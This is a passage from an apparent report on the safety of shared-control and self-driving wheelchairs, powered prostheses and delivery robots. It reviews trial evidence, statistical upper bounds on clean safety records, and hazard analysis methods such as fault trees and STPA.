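The same arithmetic can weaken a correct emergency command. If the rider sees a child the detector has missed and commands a stop while the machine commands 1 m/s, the blended speed is still 0.77 m/s. A designer can let a stop command bypass the blend, and the *SWADAPT1* chair stops whenever the rider releases the joystick. But a rider who tries to steer around the child would still get less than a quarter of the turn they commanded.

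Delays make this struggle worse. Several people who tried the *CoNav Chair* said it reacted slowly, so they pushed the joystick further, and the chair then jerked too far. The team blames the delay mainly on the wheelchair's hardware.

A *handover* is the moment when control passes from the machine to the user or back. If a self-driving wheelchair moving at 6 km/h hands over control in a situation it can't handle, and the rider needs two seconds to look up and take hold of the joystick, the chair travels 3.3 metres before the rider starts to brake and another 1.4 metres before it stops. Stopping the chair before the handover avoids this, but stopping in the middle of a road is dangerous.

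A sudden change in α, the machine's share of control, is dangerous even when the rider is alert. Suppose α is 0.8, the machine is steering straight ahead, and the rider is commanding a turn of 30 degrees per second to get an actual turn of 6. If α drops to zero, the chair turns five times as fast, although the rider's hand hasn't moved. Lowering α gradually gives the rider time to adjust.

Riders may also stop watching because the machine usually works. Suppose an attentive rider notices 95% of dangers, the machine independently detects 90%, and either can stop the chair. Together they miss 0.5%. If the rider starts to rely on the machine and notices only 40%, together they miss 6%, which is more than the 5% that the attentive rider would miss alone. The runs in the CoNav and SWADAPT1 trials lasted roughly one to three minutes, which is probably too short for such overreliance to develop.

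### Does sharing control prevent collisions?

*CoNav Chair* compared manual driving, self-driving and shared control with 21 adults without impairments. Each made two runs per mode along a 25-metre corridor, past eight whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. There were 27 collisions in manual mode, 158 in self-driving mode and 18 in shared mode. Participants used the joystick 14% of the time in shared mode and 61% in manual mode, and finished in 73 seconds in shared mode and 92 in manual mode.

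Shared control clearly reduced effort, but its safety benefit over manual driving is unclear. It had fewer collisions (18, compared with 27), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone drove manually first and with shared control last. Just before the shared runs, they had also watched the self-driving mode hit obstacles on the same course. Five of the nine runs that ended early because of a collision were in shared mode, compared with two in each of the other modes.

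The most convincing trial is *SWADAPT1*, in which 23 regular powered-wheelchair users with conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury drove with and without assistance. The assistance module measures distances around the chair, gradually changes the driver's course to avoid obstacles, and stops the chair about 15 cm short of anything straight ahead. The order of the assisted and unassisted drives was random, and neither the drivers nor the two therapists who counted collisions knew whether the assistance was on.

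On the hardest circuit, where the 62 cm wide chair had to fit through passages 75 to 110 cm wide, 61% of drivers had at least one collision without assistance, compared with 39% with assistance. Total collisions fell from 46 to 15. Assistance made the drivers about 3% slower and didn't significantly change their mental workload. Collisions didn't differ significantly on the two easier circuits.

The benefit varied between drivers. The six who each had at least four collisions without assistance went from 33 collisions in total to 2 with it. The other 17 had 13 collisions in total both with and without assistance, and five people collided more often with it. Some of the improvement among the worst six may be chance, since people selected for a bad result tend to do better next time. Still, the pattern suggests assistance mainly helps people who have trouble driving. For ethical reasons, the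 trial excluded people whose difficulties made their driving unsafe, so it may underestimate the benefit for the intended users.

There is much less evidence for people with visual impairments. One SWADAPT1 participant had a restricted field of view and another had hemineglect, a failure to notice things on one side after a stroke, but the collision table doesn't show which participants they were.

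How and colleagues first tested their braking system for people with cognitive impairments by driving it towards walls, walkers, canes and people 100 times, and it stopped every time. These tests used artificial light and a speed of 0.16 m/s, about a tenth of the 6 km/h in the earlier examples. Five care-home residents then enrolled in a driving trial, but only two finished. Those two each drove an obstacle course on five days with the system and five days without it.

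Two drivers, one with mild impairment and one with moderate impairment, had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding when they used the system. The driver with mild impairment, a 69-year-old, completed 10% of right turns without a collision when driving unaided and 100% with the system. But neither driver finished the course faster with the system, and the one with moderate impairment was slower. They followed the spoken prompts only 76% and 56% of the time. Some collisions still happened, including some within the camera's view, even though the system had passed all 100 earlier tests.

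In a larger trial, which How and colleagues summarise, eighteen mostly older adults with physical or cognitive disabilities drove the CARMEN wheelchair through a household course. Some couldn't finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished when it also shared the steering. Shared steering was generally more efficient, except for people with high cognitive ability, who may have "fought the assistance".

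### Legs that misread a step

A powered prosthesis or exoskeleton also has to infer what its user intends, for example whether the next step will be on level ground or down a stair. A wheelchair that misjudges its user's intent can often stop while the user corrects it, but a prosthesis or exoskeleton may already be carrying the user's weight.

Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang deliberately made a powered prosthetic knee use the wrong walking mode while five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees walked on it. According to NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014), users often didn't notice errors that were brief or that happened when the leg carried no weight. The errors that upset balance most also involved a large change in mechanical work, meaning the knee added or removed much more energy than the user intended. A motor's work is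 its torque multiplied by the angle it turns through, so a brief wrong torque usually changes the work very little.

In *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied brief errors under load by giving seven above-knee amputees the wrong knee torque for 200 milliseconds, about 168 times each. The participants rated the effect, using "medium" for an instability they could recover from and "large" for one that was hard to recover from. A harness protected them from falls.

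The team had chosen the torques in an earlier session so that about 56 of each person's 168 errors should have felt "large". On average, participants rated only 29 that way, and individual totals ranged from 12 to 43. The participants may have learned to recover, since the team's earlier work had found that people kept changing their strategy. They also knew that errors were coming, which someone walking in everyday life would not.

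Step length and several standard measures of balance largely overlapped with their values in normal walking, even when participants felt unstable. Motion around the prosthetic knee and the movement of pressure under the prosthetic foot matched their stability ratings better, but in only three or four of the seven participants, depending on the direction of the torque. A controller that monitored only step length could miss errors that its user felt.

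Exoskeleton studies also show that timing matters. *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* reports timing errors in fewer than 1% of steps with a powered hip exoskeleton. Users mostly didn't feel errors early in a foot's time on the ground, but they usually felt errors near the end of it, when the motor should start to swing the leg forward. The worst errors were late or missing help with this swing, which caused a mild misstep because users had come to expect the help. These results come from steady walking on level ground. Even at a 0.5% error rate, someone who takes 2,000 steps a day would experience ten errors.

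The harm a mistake does also depends on its type. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a review, explains that confusing level walking with going up a ramp often does little harm because the movements are similar, but confusing it with going down stairs can cause a catastrophic loss of balance. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* notes that some commercial prosthetic legs don't distinguish ramp ascent from level walking.

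As with detectors, overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. A prosthetic leg that made 30 errors in 1,000 steps, all from confusing level ground with gentle ramps, would be 97% accurate. One that made ten, all at the top of a staircase, would be 99% accurate but far more dangerous. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues proposed counting "critical errors", the ones that threaten balance. According to *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, error rates in prosthesis control are much higher when the user changes from one kind of walking to another, which is when errors are most likely to cause injury.

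Recognition can also be right but late. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* reports average delays of 300 to 1,000 milliseconds at these mode changes, while a step takes roughly half a second. That exoskeleton has flexible and freely moving parts, which make a fall less likely when the mode is wrong. Many commercial devices have the user switch modes instead of inferring the change, but this interrupts the user's walking.

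Learned controllers are also vulnerable to distribution shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) points out that if the wearer makes an unfamiliar movement or a sensor drops out, the controller still makes a prediction and the motor still acts on it. One remedy is to switch the assistance off when the data look unfamiliar, but in a study the paper cites, users trusted a system less after it unexpectedly withdrew assistance on 2% to 5% of steps.

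### Who should have the final say?

The case for letting the machine overrule the user starts with human error. *Are human drivers a liability or an asset?* (Sanders, Haddad and Langner) cites an estimate that 75% to 96% of accidents involve human error, although the figure comes from an insurer's review of shipping. Such figures also leave out the accidents that people prevent, because nobody files a report when a driver notices a problem and steers away.

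Sanders and colleagues recorded near misses, defined as coming within a set distance of an object, while 15 staff and students drove a wheelchair through obstacle courses. They attributed 48% of 103 near misses to human error, but only 33% of collisions. This could mean that drivers correct many of their own mistakes in time to avoid a collision. However, the paper's text reverses this comparison, and it attributes 2% of collisions to equipment, which would be less than half of one of the 21 collisions detected. The closest near misses mostly disappeared when automatic avoidance was on, but Sanders and colleagues conclude that it is still uncertain whether semi-autonomous driving will reduce accidents overall.

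A stronger argument for overruling the user is that some people may otherwise get no powered wheelchair. How and colleagues report that about 65% of older adults in Canadian institutions have cognitive impairments, and that many institutions ban powered wheelchairs because of the risk of collisions. For residents of these institutions, a chair that sometimes blocks a command could still allow much more freedom than being pushed.

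The machine may drive worse than the user. When driving itself, the *CoNav Chair* hit obstacles almost six times as often as novices did with a joystick. Of the 21 participants, 15 preferred shared control, six preferred manual control, and none preferred the self-driving mode. People who had used a joystick or wheelchair before were more likely to choose manual control. Zhou and colleagues argue that people whose chair makes all the decisions may feel like "marionettes".

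Users also know things that the sensors can't detect, such as when a person in a doorway is about to move. They sometimes need to get very close to objects, and a chair that always stops short could prevent them from pulling up to a table or getting into bed. How and colleagues had not yet tested either task.

Whether the machine should block a command depends on how often its alarms are right and on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the command really is dangerous when the machine raises an alarm, H the harm if the command goes ahead and C the harm of blocking a safe command. Blocking is worthwhile if

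p·H > (1 − p)·C.

In the earlier example, where a stopping system raises 36 false alarms for every two real dangers, H has to be more than 18 times C for the system to be justified in overriding the rider. That is plausible in a corridor, where a false alarm delays the rider by a few seconds and a real danger may break the rider's leg. In the middle of a road, blocking a safe command can leave the rider in front of a car, so C may be as large as H, and the same system should leave the decision to the rider.

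The right balance also depends on the person and can change as they learn. How and colleagues describe a smart wheelchair for children with physical or cognitive impairments that could follow a line on the floor and stop when its bumper touched something. In a test with four children who had cerebral palsy, the trainers reduced the assistance as each child improved. After eight weeks, three of them had learned at least three driving skills they could use without help.

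## What do trials and deployed machines show, and how much do they prove?

At the end of REXASI-PRO, the partners tested the DFKI wheelchair with 52 people from outside the project, recruited in Genoa under the supervision of neuro-rehabilitation experts. According to Mandel and colleagues, 16 people aged 18 to 60 rode the chair, and the other 36 formed crowds around it. Everyone in the crowds was between 18 and 40, so the study can't show how the chair behaves around children or elderly people.

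### Sixteen riders and five trips

Each rider first practised driving around cardboard boxes with the joystick and the driving assistant, then practised choosing a destination by voice. Each rider then made five trips. On the first, the chair drove itself from the conference room to the coffee machine with no crowd around. On the second, the rider drove it back with the joystick and the driving assistant. The chair drove itself on the last three trips, first with the crowd walking alongside, then past people standing in the lobby, and finally with the crowd coming towards it.

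Riders could stop any self-driven trip by letting go of the joystick. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If a rider let go just before the chair touched someone, the trip would look like a success for the navigation software, even though the rider had prevented the collision. Mandel and colleagues treat the share of time riders kept the joystick pushed over as a sign of their trust. Judging the software would also require knowing where riders let go and what the chair would have done next.

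The team concludes that the chair reliably avoided fixed and moving obstacles. Their evidence is that the recorded paths keep to a narrow band in the corridors and include some complicated evasive manoeuvres, and that the driving assistant rarely had to correct the planner. But their March 2026 presentation of the study contains no count of contacts or completed trips.

Participants in the DFKI study rated the chair on pairs of opposite words, from −3 to +3. They gave it 2.4 for being secure, but only 1.2 for being predictable and 0.5 for speed. Compared with 468 other studies that used the same questionnaire, the chair ranked in the top 10% for dependability and the top 25% for efficiency. Riders and crowd members also scored its behaviour around people from 1 to 5:

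| Crowd | Riders' score | Crowd's score |
|---|---|---|
| Walking the same way as the chair | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Walking towards the chair | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Standing | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Some participants felt that the crowd walking in the same direction had impeded them. When asked whether the chair had reached its destination by itself, participants averaged 4.7, where 5 meant "always", so not everyone thought it always had. These ratings are good, but they measure how the ride felt, and a rider who has never seen the chair fail to detect a person cannot know how often it would.

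All of this concerns the hand-written planner, because the imitation network that DFKI trained on about 35 hours of driving wasn't stable enough for prolonged use. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official progress report to the EU, also records that the network performed worse and coped less well with new situations than the team first expected.

Short tests can hide a weakness of this kind. Suppose a controller fails on average once in 20 minutes of driving. It will get through a one-minute demonstration about 95% of the time (e^(−1/20)) but through a one-hour session only about 5% of the time (e^(−3)). Even a dozen clean one-minute demonstrations would therefore not show that a controller can run reliably for hours.

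The same official report rates the camera-based driving assistant at technology readiness level 5 after the tests in populated indoor spaces. On the EU's nine-level scale, level 5 means developers have validated the technology in a relevant environment. Level 9 is for systems with a proven record in everyday operation.

### Hospital corridors and airport terminals

In *Safety and feasibility of in-hospital autonomous transportation using a driverless mobility*, Takahashi, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) did count collisions, and they observed no collisions or other adverse events. In early 2022, 51 patients, most of them with back, hip or knee disorders, rode a driverless WHILL chair along a straight 100-metre route through a Japanese hospital, from the orthopaedic reception to the payment counter. Ceiling cameras recorded how the chair met and overtook other people.

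Even so, 26 of the 51 patients said they had felt in danger at some point. Eleven felt it when the chair passed other patients, four when it stopped suddenly and two when it didn't move smoothly around people. A feeling of danger isn't proof of a near miss, since a chair that stops suddenly may be working as intended. Measuring the clearance in the footage each time the chair passed a person could have helped to show whether there were near misses, but the team did no engineering analysis.

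Takahashi and colleagues write that the trial established the chair's safety, but 51 rides are too few to establish that. They acknowledge that the sample was small, the period was short, and the route was straight and included no lift. They also excluded people who couldn't walk at all and regularly used wheelchairs, who would depend on such a chair most.

Airport deployments cover far more rides, and WHILL says that more than a million of them have led to no injury claims. An injury claim is a demand for compensation, so the figure wouldn't include bruises that travellers ignored or near misses in which a bystander jumped out of the way. It also can't show that the chairs are safer than ordinary wheelchairs pushed by airport staff unless somebody publishes the claim rate for those.

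The record reflects the whole service, not just its software. An earlier version of WHILL's *Autonomous Service* page gives the top speed as 2.2 mph, or about 1 m/s, and remote staff watch the chairs and can override them. If staff intervene often, they deserve some of the credit, but WHILL's September announcement doesn't give the number of interventions.

A study by Waymo (2023), which runs driverless taxis, provides a more informative record. The insurer Swiss Re had studied crashes that led to liability claims against the company. Waymo's study covered every crash in 7.14 million miles driven with no human behind the wheel, however slight the damage and whatever part its car had played. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the study used crash reports filed with the US road-safety regulator, so other researchers can check the reports and repeat the count.

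A pilot at Baltimore/Washington airport is at a much earlier stage. *Advanced Mobility for People with Disabilities* (Jeihani, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public demonstration in which the chair followed a predefined path at walking pace from the terminal entrance to a ticket counter and through the security checkpoint. Students supervised it and sent it commands from a phone. The team had found problems with how the system established its starting location, and lists better recovery from such errors among its next steps. It also says it has no large passenger trial or navigation error rates. The demonstration shows that the chair can complete the route under supervision, but not how often it would go wrong unsupervised.

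### Broken glass in Chicago

Pavement delivery robots pass bystanders who never agreed to take part in a trial. In March 2026, two of these robots broke the glass of Chicago bus shelters within a week, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. A security camera recorded a Serve Robotics machine rolling into a side panel, which shattered over the robot and the pavement. A Coco Robotics machine hit the other shelter. The crash-test figures for blows at walking speed don't cover the harm that falling glass could do to somebody waiting for a bus.

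Coco called its crash "rare" and "isolated" and said that its robots only go about 5 mph and that this was their first collision "with a structure like this" in more than one million miles of deliveries. Coco had opened an internal investigation, and Serve said it was reviewing what had happened. The city's departments confirmed that the robots had made the first contact with the glass.

The cause of both crashes remains unknown, and the companies' published statements don't make clear whether software or a remote operator was driving. If the software was driving, it may have failed to detect the glass, which is a known difficulty for lidar. If an operator was driving, a delayed picture or a narrow camera view might be to blame, and the crash would provide little evidence about any learned component. Control can also switch between the software and an operator during a trip, so an incident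 log needs to record which was driving in the seconds before contact.

In the previous year, the two companies had covered nearly 30,000 miles of pavement in Chicago and reported only a handful of safety incidents. In one case, a 33-year-old man trying to catch a bus said he tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said he had walked away with no visible marks, but the company later processed a claim on his behalf. In other incidents, someone recovered a Coco robot from a canal in July, and three Serve robots ended up overturned in December, including two that had been standing still.

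The news site MyJoyOnline reports complaints about robots getting in the way. John Roberts, who started a petition to suspend the robots across Chicago, says that people often have to step into the street to let them pass, and that he saw a report of someone being struck by a robot's safety flag. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, says he saw a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, and broken-down robots blocking the way. Starship Technologies, which supplies delivery robots in Britain, replies that its machines are polite and programmed to be careful. Some of Roberts's examples are second-hand, and neither he nor Kassakhian can say how many robots passed without trouble.

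These complaints don't mention wheelchair users, but an obstruction would affect them more than most pedestrians. If a 60 cm wide robot breaks down in the middle of a 1.8 metre wide pavement, it leaves 60 cm on either side. Most people can squeeze past or step off the kerb, but a 65 cm wide wheelchair doesn't fit, so its user has to turn back to the last dropped kerb and continue in the road. A collision log would not include this incident because there was no contact.

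### What can a clean record rule out?

Suppose that a machine has a probability p of a collision on each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of completing n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound means that if p were any higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than 1 in 20. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

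The 16 riders of the DFKI chair took four self-driven trips each, 64 in total. If none of these trips ended in contact, the upper bound on the collision rate is 4.6% per trip. The trial would therefore not rule out one collision in every 22 trips, which would be intolerable in a hospital. The table applies the same formula to other records, including the multicentre study of the ABLE exoskeleton, which recorded no falls.

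| Record | Event that did not occur | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFKI chair, all self-driven trips | Contact (if there was none) | 64 trips | 4.6% per trip |
| DFKI chair, oncoming crowd only | Contact (if there was none) | 16 trips | 17% per trip |
| Hospital chair (Takahashi and colleagues) | Collision | 51 rides | 5.7% per ride |
| ABLE exoskeleton | Fall | 242 sessions | 1.2% per session |
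| Airport chairs (WHILL) | Injury claim | 1,000,000 rides | 0.0003% per ride |

At the upper bound, somebody who trained with the exoskeleton three times a week would fall almost twice a year.

Repeated runs by the same person weaken these bounds, because they aren't fully independent. A rider who sits upright, keeps both arms in and watches the corridor is likely to do so on all four trips. If each of several riders makes m runs and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same rider, n runs are worth roughly

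n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the 64 trips are worth about 34, and the bound rises to 8.5%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 16, and the bound is 17%. Recruiting more riders reduces this problem, but every trip also used one of two identical chairs in the same building. Sixty-four trips past the same glass door are close to a single test of whether the chair can detect glass.

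Most trials include far too few rides to show that a rare event is rare. Showing with the same confidence that collisions happen less than once in 10,000 rides takes about 30,000 rides without a collision. The four chairs in the Zurich Airport trial that Falconer describes would need just over a year to complete that many if each made 20 rides a day. They would need about a century to show that collisions happen less than once in a million rides.

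### One crash in a million miles

Coco's record contains one event, so the rule of three doesn't apply. If crashes of this kind happen at a constant rate of λ per million miles, the probability of at most one in a million miles is

e^(−λ)(1 + λ).

The probability of at most one crash falls to 5% when the expected number of crashes, λ, is 4.74. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 4.7 crashes per million miles, or slightly less because Coco claims more than a million miles. The corresponding lower bound is 0.05, so a single crash is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of about 90.

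The choice of category is a bigger problem than the wide range. Coco counted collisions with a structure like a bus shelter, but it chose that category after a robot had hit one. Suppose there are 20 kinds of unusual accident, each happening once in 20 million miles. The probability that at least one of them occurs within a million miles is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Whichever occurs first, the company can truthfully call it the first of its kind. But the rate that matters to the public is the total, one accident per million miles, which is 20 times the rate of any single kind. To avoid this problem, a company or city has to fix broad categories, such as "any contact with a person" and "any damage to property", before it starts counting.

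Critics can make the same mistake. Daniel La Spata, a Chicago alderman, said of two crashes that "two in seven days is not great", but he chose the seven-day period only after both crashes had happened. Two independent accidents will sometimes fall in the same week by chance.

Coco's million miles also come from more than one city. In Chicago, Coco and Serve together covered nearly 30,000 miles in a year, about 3% as many. Even if neither company had hit a shelter during those miles, the upper bound for Chicago alone would have been about 100 crashes per million miles. A good record elsewhere is some reassurance, but Chicago could still be much harder for these robots.

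### Injuries and near misses that nobody counts

We must correct a bound on reported events for under-reporting before using it as a bound on actual events. If a share r of injuries leads to a claim, zero claims in n rides gives an upper bound of 3/(r·n) injuries per ride. For WHILL's million rides, the bound is 3 injuries per million rides if every injury leads to a claim. If only one in 100 does, the bound is 300 per million, or one in about 3,300 rides. Without a survey of airport passengers, any value of r for them is a guess.

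Research has the same weakness. Most of the exoskeleton studies in the systematic review mentioned earlier did not report whether adverse effects occurred, which does not mean that there were none.

Comparing two separate lists of incidents gives an estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a city's log contains 12 incidents, residents' complaints describe 10, and three appear on both lists. The complaints then cover a quarter of the logged incidents. If they also cover a quarter of all incidents, the true total is about 40, although the two lists together contain only 19. This method assumes that the lists are independent. Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both, in which case the true total is higher than 40.

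Near misses are more common than collisions, so a trial can measure their rate sooner. The typical relative error of a count of N is about 1/√N, which is 50% for four collisions but 10% for 100 near misses. If near misses fell from 100 to 50 with a new version of the software, the team could be fairly confident of an improvement, whereas a fall from four collisions to two could easily be chance.

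However, near misses can be used as a proxy for collisions only if the two have similar causes. In the wheelchair experiment by Sanders and colleagues, human error accounted for a larger share of near misses than of collisions. An update that only improved the drivers' steering might therefore reduce near misses more than collisions.

A chair's own sensors are also a poor source of near-miss data. If the detector misses a person and the chair passes 5 cm from their foot, the chair's log shows an empty corridor. The most dangerous near misses are therefore the most likely to be missing from the log. Independent cameras, like those on the hospital ceiling, can capture them, but somebody still has to review the footage and measure the distances.

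### When the machine changes

A million rides are evidence about the software, places and passengers involved. WHILL listed 15 airports and three other facilities when it had completed 600,000 rides, and its *Autonomous Service* page listed 26 airports and further facilities by one million. An airport that joined recently may have contributed only 1,000 rides. If its floors, lighting and crowds differ from those elsewhere, the upper bound that applies there is the one from its own record, 3 claims per 1,000 rides, which is 1,000 times higher than the bound for the whole service.

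Software updates cause the same difficulty. One way to handle them is to give each ride on an older version a weight w between 0 and 1 and use

n = n_new + w·n_old

in the rule of three. Suppose that 50,000 of a million rides without a claim came after the latest update. If the old rides count in full, the upper bound is 3 claims per million rides. If they count half, it is 5.7, and if they don't count at all, it is 60. These figures differ by a factor of 20, although the rides are the same.

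The right value of w depends on what has changed. A new voice for the touchscreen hardly affects the chance of a collision, so w can stay close to 1. A retrained person detector may miss people whom the old one found, so w should be much lower. If DFKI replaces its planner with a network, as it hopes to, the 64 trips will still provide some evidence about the driving assistant but almost none about how the new controller chooses a path.

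### Starting from what is already known

Bayesian statistics offers a more systematic way to combine a trial with other evidence. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution for p before the trial. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). After n runs without a collision, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n).

The Beta(1, 1) prior treats every value of p as equally likely before any trips. After 64 trips without a collision, it gives a 95% probability that p is below 4.5%. This is almost the same as the earlier bound, but it is a direct statement about p, which is what most people want to know. The analyst can also use the same framework to give each rider and each building its own collision rate and estimate how much those rates vary, instead of treating 64 trips by 16 people as interchangeable.

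A developer might prefer a more optimistic prior, based on simulations or on a similar chair. For example, Beta(1, 199) has an average of one collision in 200 trips. It gives a 95% probability that p is below 1.5% before anyone has ridden the chair, and 64 clean trips lower that limit only to 1.1%. Most of the apparent reassurance therefore comes from the prior rather than the trial.

A hospital considering buying the chair doesn't have to accept that prior. It can repeat the calculation with its own prior and compare the results. If the hospital starts from Beta(1, 1), the limits after 64 clean trips are 4.5% for the hospital and 1.1% for the developer. After 3,000 clean trips, both would be about 0.1%.

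## How are hazards found before people are exposed to them?

Every trial ride exposes people to any dangers the developers have overlooked. In a *hazard analysis*, developers first list on paper the ways a machine could hurt someone. They can then test for these dangers in simulation or with dummies before anyone rides in the machine.

Suppose a wheelchair is driving itself along a corridor at 6 km/h when a child steps out of a doorway 2.5 metres ahead and stands still. With the half-second delay and gentle braking assumed earlier, the chair stops 28 cm short of the child. Analysts have several methods for working out how someone could still be hurt, and each tends to reveal different problems.

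### Working back from the injury

In a *fault tree*, analysts put the injury at the top, write its direct causes underneath, and then do the same for each cause. They join the causes with OR where any one is enough and with AND where all have to occur together. If the chair has a camera and a lidar, a simple tree for the doorway is

collision = B or (C and L),

where B means that the brakes fail, C that the camera system misses the child and L that the lidar does. A brake failure is enough to cause a collision by itself, so it deserves attention first.

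If a robot's camera misses 5% of children, its lidar misses 2%, and the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same child 0.1% of the time. But a half-open door can hide a child from both sensors. If that happens in 1% of encounters, the combined miss rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the estimate that leaves out the door.

An early example is the fault tree for Rolland, a University of Bremen wheelchair with 27 sonar sensors and a top speed of 6 km/h. In *Safety in Robotics*, Lankenau, Meyer and Krieg-Brückner describe one branch, which covers these sensors. The sensors can overestimate the distance to an obstacle, break down undetected, or miss certain kinds of obstacle. The team split the overestimates into runs of up to n wrong readings and longer runs.

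They then turned the tree into safety requirements by negating the causes at the ends of its branches. For the doorway, the requirement is "the brakes work, and the camera or the lidar reports the child". Rolland stored its measurements in a map so that a brief sonar error wouldn't erase an obstacle. It removed obstacles from the map after a time limit set in the fault tree, because people move away.

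The Bremen team also used model checking, in which a program explores the states that a simplified model of the system can reach. They fed artificial events into the model and used the fault tree to judge whether the outcome was hazardous.

Lankenau and colleagues concluded that the chair would not collide with anything as long as there were no stairs, every obstacle was widest at the height of the sensors, and there were no "active" obstacles. An active obstacle is presumably anything that moves into the chair, in which case the guarantee would not cover the child in the doorway. They also describe modelling the environment as very complex.

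Learned components make the negation step harder. An engineer can write "the detector reports the child" as a requirement, but no training procedure guarantees that it is always true, so the tree needs a probability at that point. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, had difficulty obtaining such probabilities for a search-and-rescue robot. Failure rates for software and human error were much harder to obtain than those for hardware, and even the published hardware rates may not hold in a disaster area.

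### Encounters that aren't part of the task

A fault tree contains only the causes somebody thinks of. Many methods therefore use *guidewords*, prompts such as "omission" or "late" that analysts apply to each of the machine's functions. In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues at Bristol Robotics Laboratory spent six sessions applying a standard set of guidewords to the design of a robot waiter. The sessions produced some useful requirements, such as proximity sensors on the arm to stop it hitting the table.

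However, the team's discussion kept shifting from the robot's internal faults to its surroundings. A robot that crosses a room too fast may hit a chair or a child, and the severity depends almost entirely on which it hits. The guidewords didn't help the team list what the robot might encounter. Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in a published analysis of the RobuWalker, a robotic walker that helps people stand up and can drive itself across a room to them. The analysis recorded no hazards from people or things unrelated to the walker's task.

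Their alternative, *environmental survey hazard analysis*, starts with the surroundings. Analysts work through three groups:

- the background, such as floors, doors, lighting and temperature
- obstacles, which they sort by shape into points, lines, surfaces and solid objects
- agents, meaning automatic machines, other robots, animals and people.

For each item, they record how the robot normally interacts with it, how the interaction can fail, what harm could follow and what would reduce the risk.

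If the wheelchair's task is to reach a coffee machine, the task description won't mention a child. A survey of the corridor lists the child under "people", the raised threshold under "lines", and the ball that rolls out ahead of the child under "moving objects". The row for the child might include slowing down near open doors, fitting a softer front to the chair, and asking staff to keep the door shut.

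Three small trials followed. In the first, four people spent less than two hours applying the method to the robot waiter. They identified many safety requirements, but needed the researchers' help with the worksheet and ignored one of its columns. A group working on the rescue robot said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed, but nobody involved knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the results.

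In the most extensive trial, a master's student studied a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student's list of hazards included full-height mirrors, walking sticks and children who play with the robot. The suggested measures for staircases ranged from a sensor pointing at the floor to a baby gate. But the student brainstormed the list and didn't survey a care home.

The trials suggest that the method prompts people to think more widely. They don't show what share of the hazards it finds, because none compared the results with those of another method or with a list of known hazards. A full analysis of one robot would test whether the method is comprehensive, but Dogramadzi and colleagues left that for later.

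### When is "continue forward" unsafe?

A chair can also hit the child when every part works as designed. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first draw the control loop. On a self-driving wheelchair, software sends commands to the motors, sensors report what happens, and the rider can intervene.

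The analysis itself has two steps, according to *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019). Analysts take each command and look for situations in which it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time. They then look for the causes. For "continue forward" at the doorway, the first step might produce this table:

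| The command "continue forward" is | Example of harm |
|---|---|
| Missing | The chair halts in front of the doorway, and a child running out falls over the footrests |
| Wrongly given | The child is standing in the chair's path, and the chair drives on |
| Too early | The chair sets off again while the child is still crossing |
| Too late | The chair waits so long that the child decides to cross, and then it sets off |
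| Held too long | The camera image freezes, and the chair keeps going after the child appears |
| Stopped too soon | The chair halts halfway past, and the door swings into the rider's arm |

In two of these rows the chair hurts someone by standing still, so a designer can't assume that stopping is always safe.

In the second step, the analysts might trace "held too long" to a motor controller that keeps executing its last command until it receives a new one. The remedy is to make commands expire. With a limit of a tenth of a second, a chair moving at 6 km/h travels an extra 17 cm if the camera freezes, and still stops 11 cm short of the child. The limit has to run from when the camera image was taken, because a planner that is still running could keep renewing its command from a frozen image.

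Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, analysed the hazards of MammoBot, a prototype with two robot arms. It supports patients who can't hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray, when staff must stay away because of the radiation. Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives mapped out the procedure together. The team used STPA to find unsafe interactions with users and SHARD, a guideword method, to find technical and procedural deviations.

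Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the system's state, rather than from broken parts. The team turned these hazards into requirements that make safety depend less on people's timing. The design already lets the arms move or the X-ray fire only when the patient's posture has passed a check, the system is ready and the radiographer has approved.

Wheelchair riders can misread a machine in the same way. If the chair slows near the doorway because of a bump in the floor, the rider may assume it has detected the child and leave the joystick alone. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) also applies STPA to users' errors, in tasks such as a robot handing medicine to a patient.

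Molloy and McDermid report that STPA has limitations when a person and a machine share control, although analysts can extend its models to help. When a wheelchair blends two safe commands, the result can still be dangerous, as in the earlier example of the pillar, so analysts have to examine the blended command as well.

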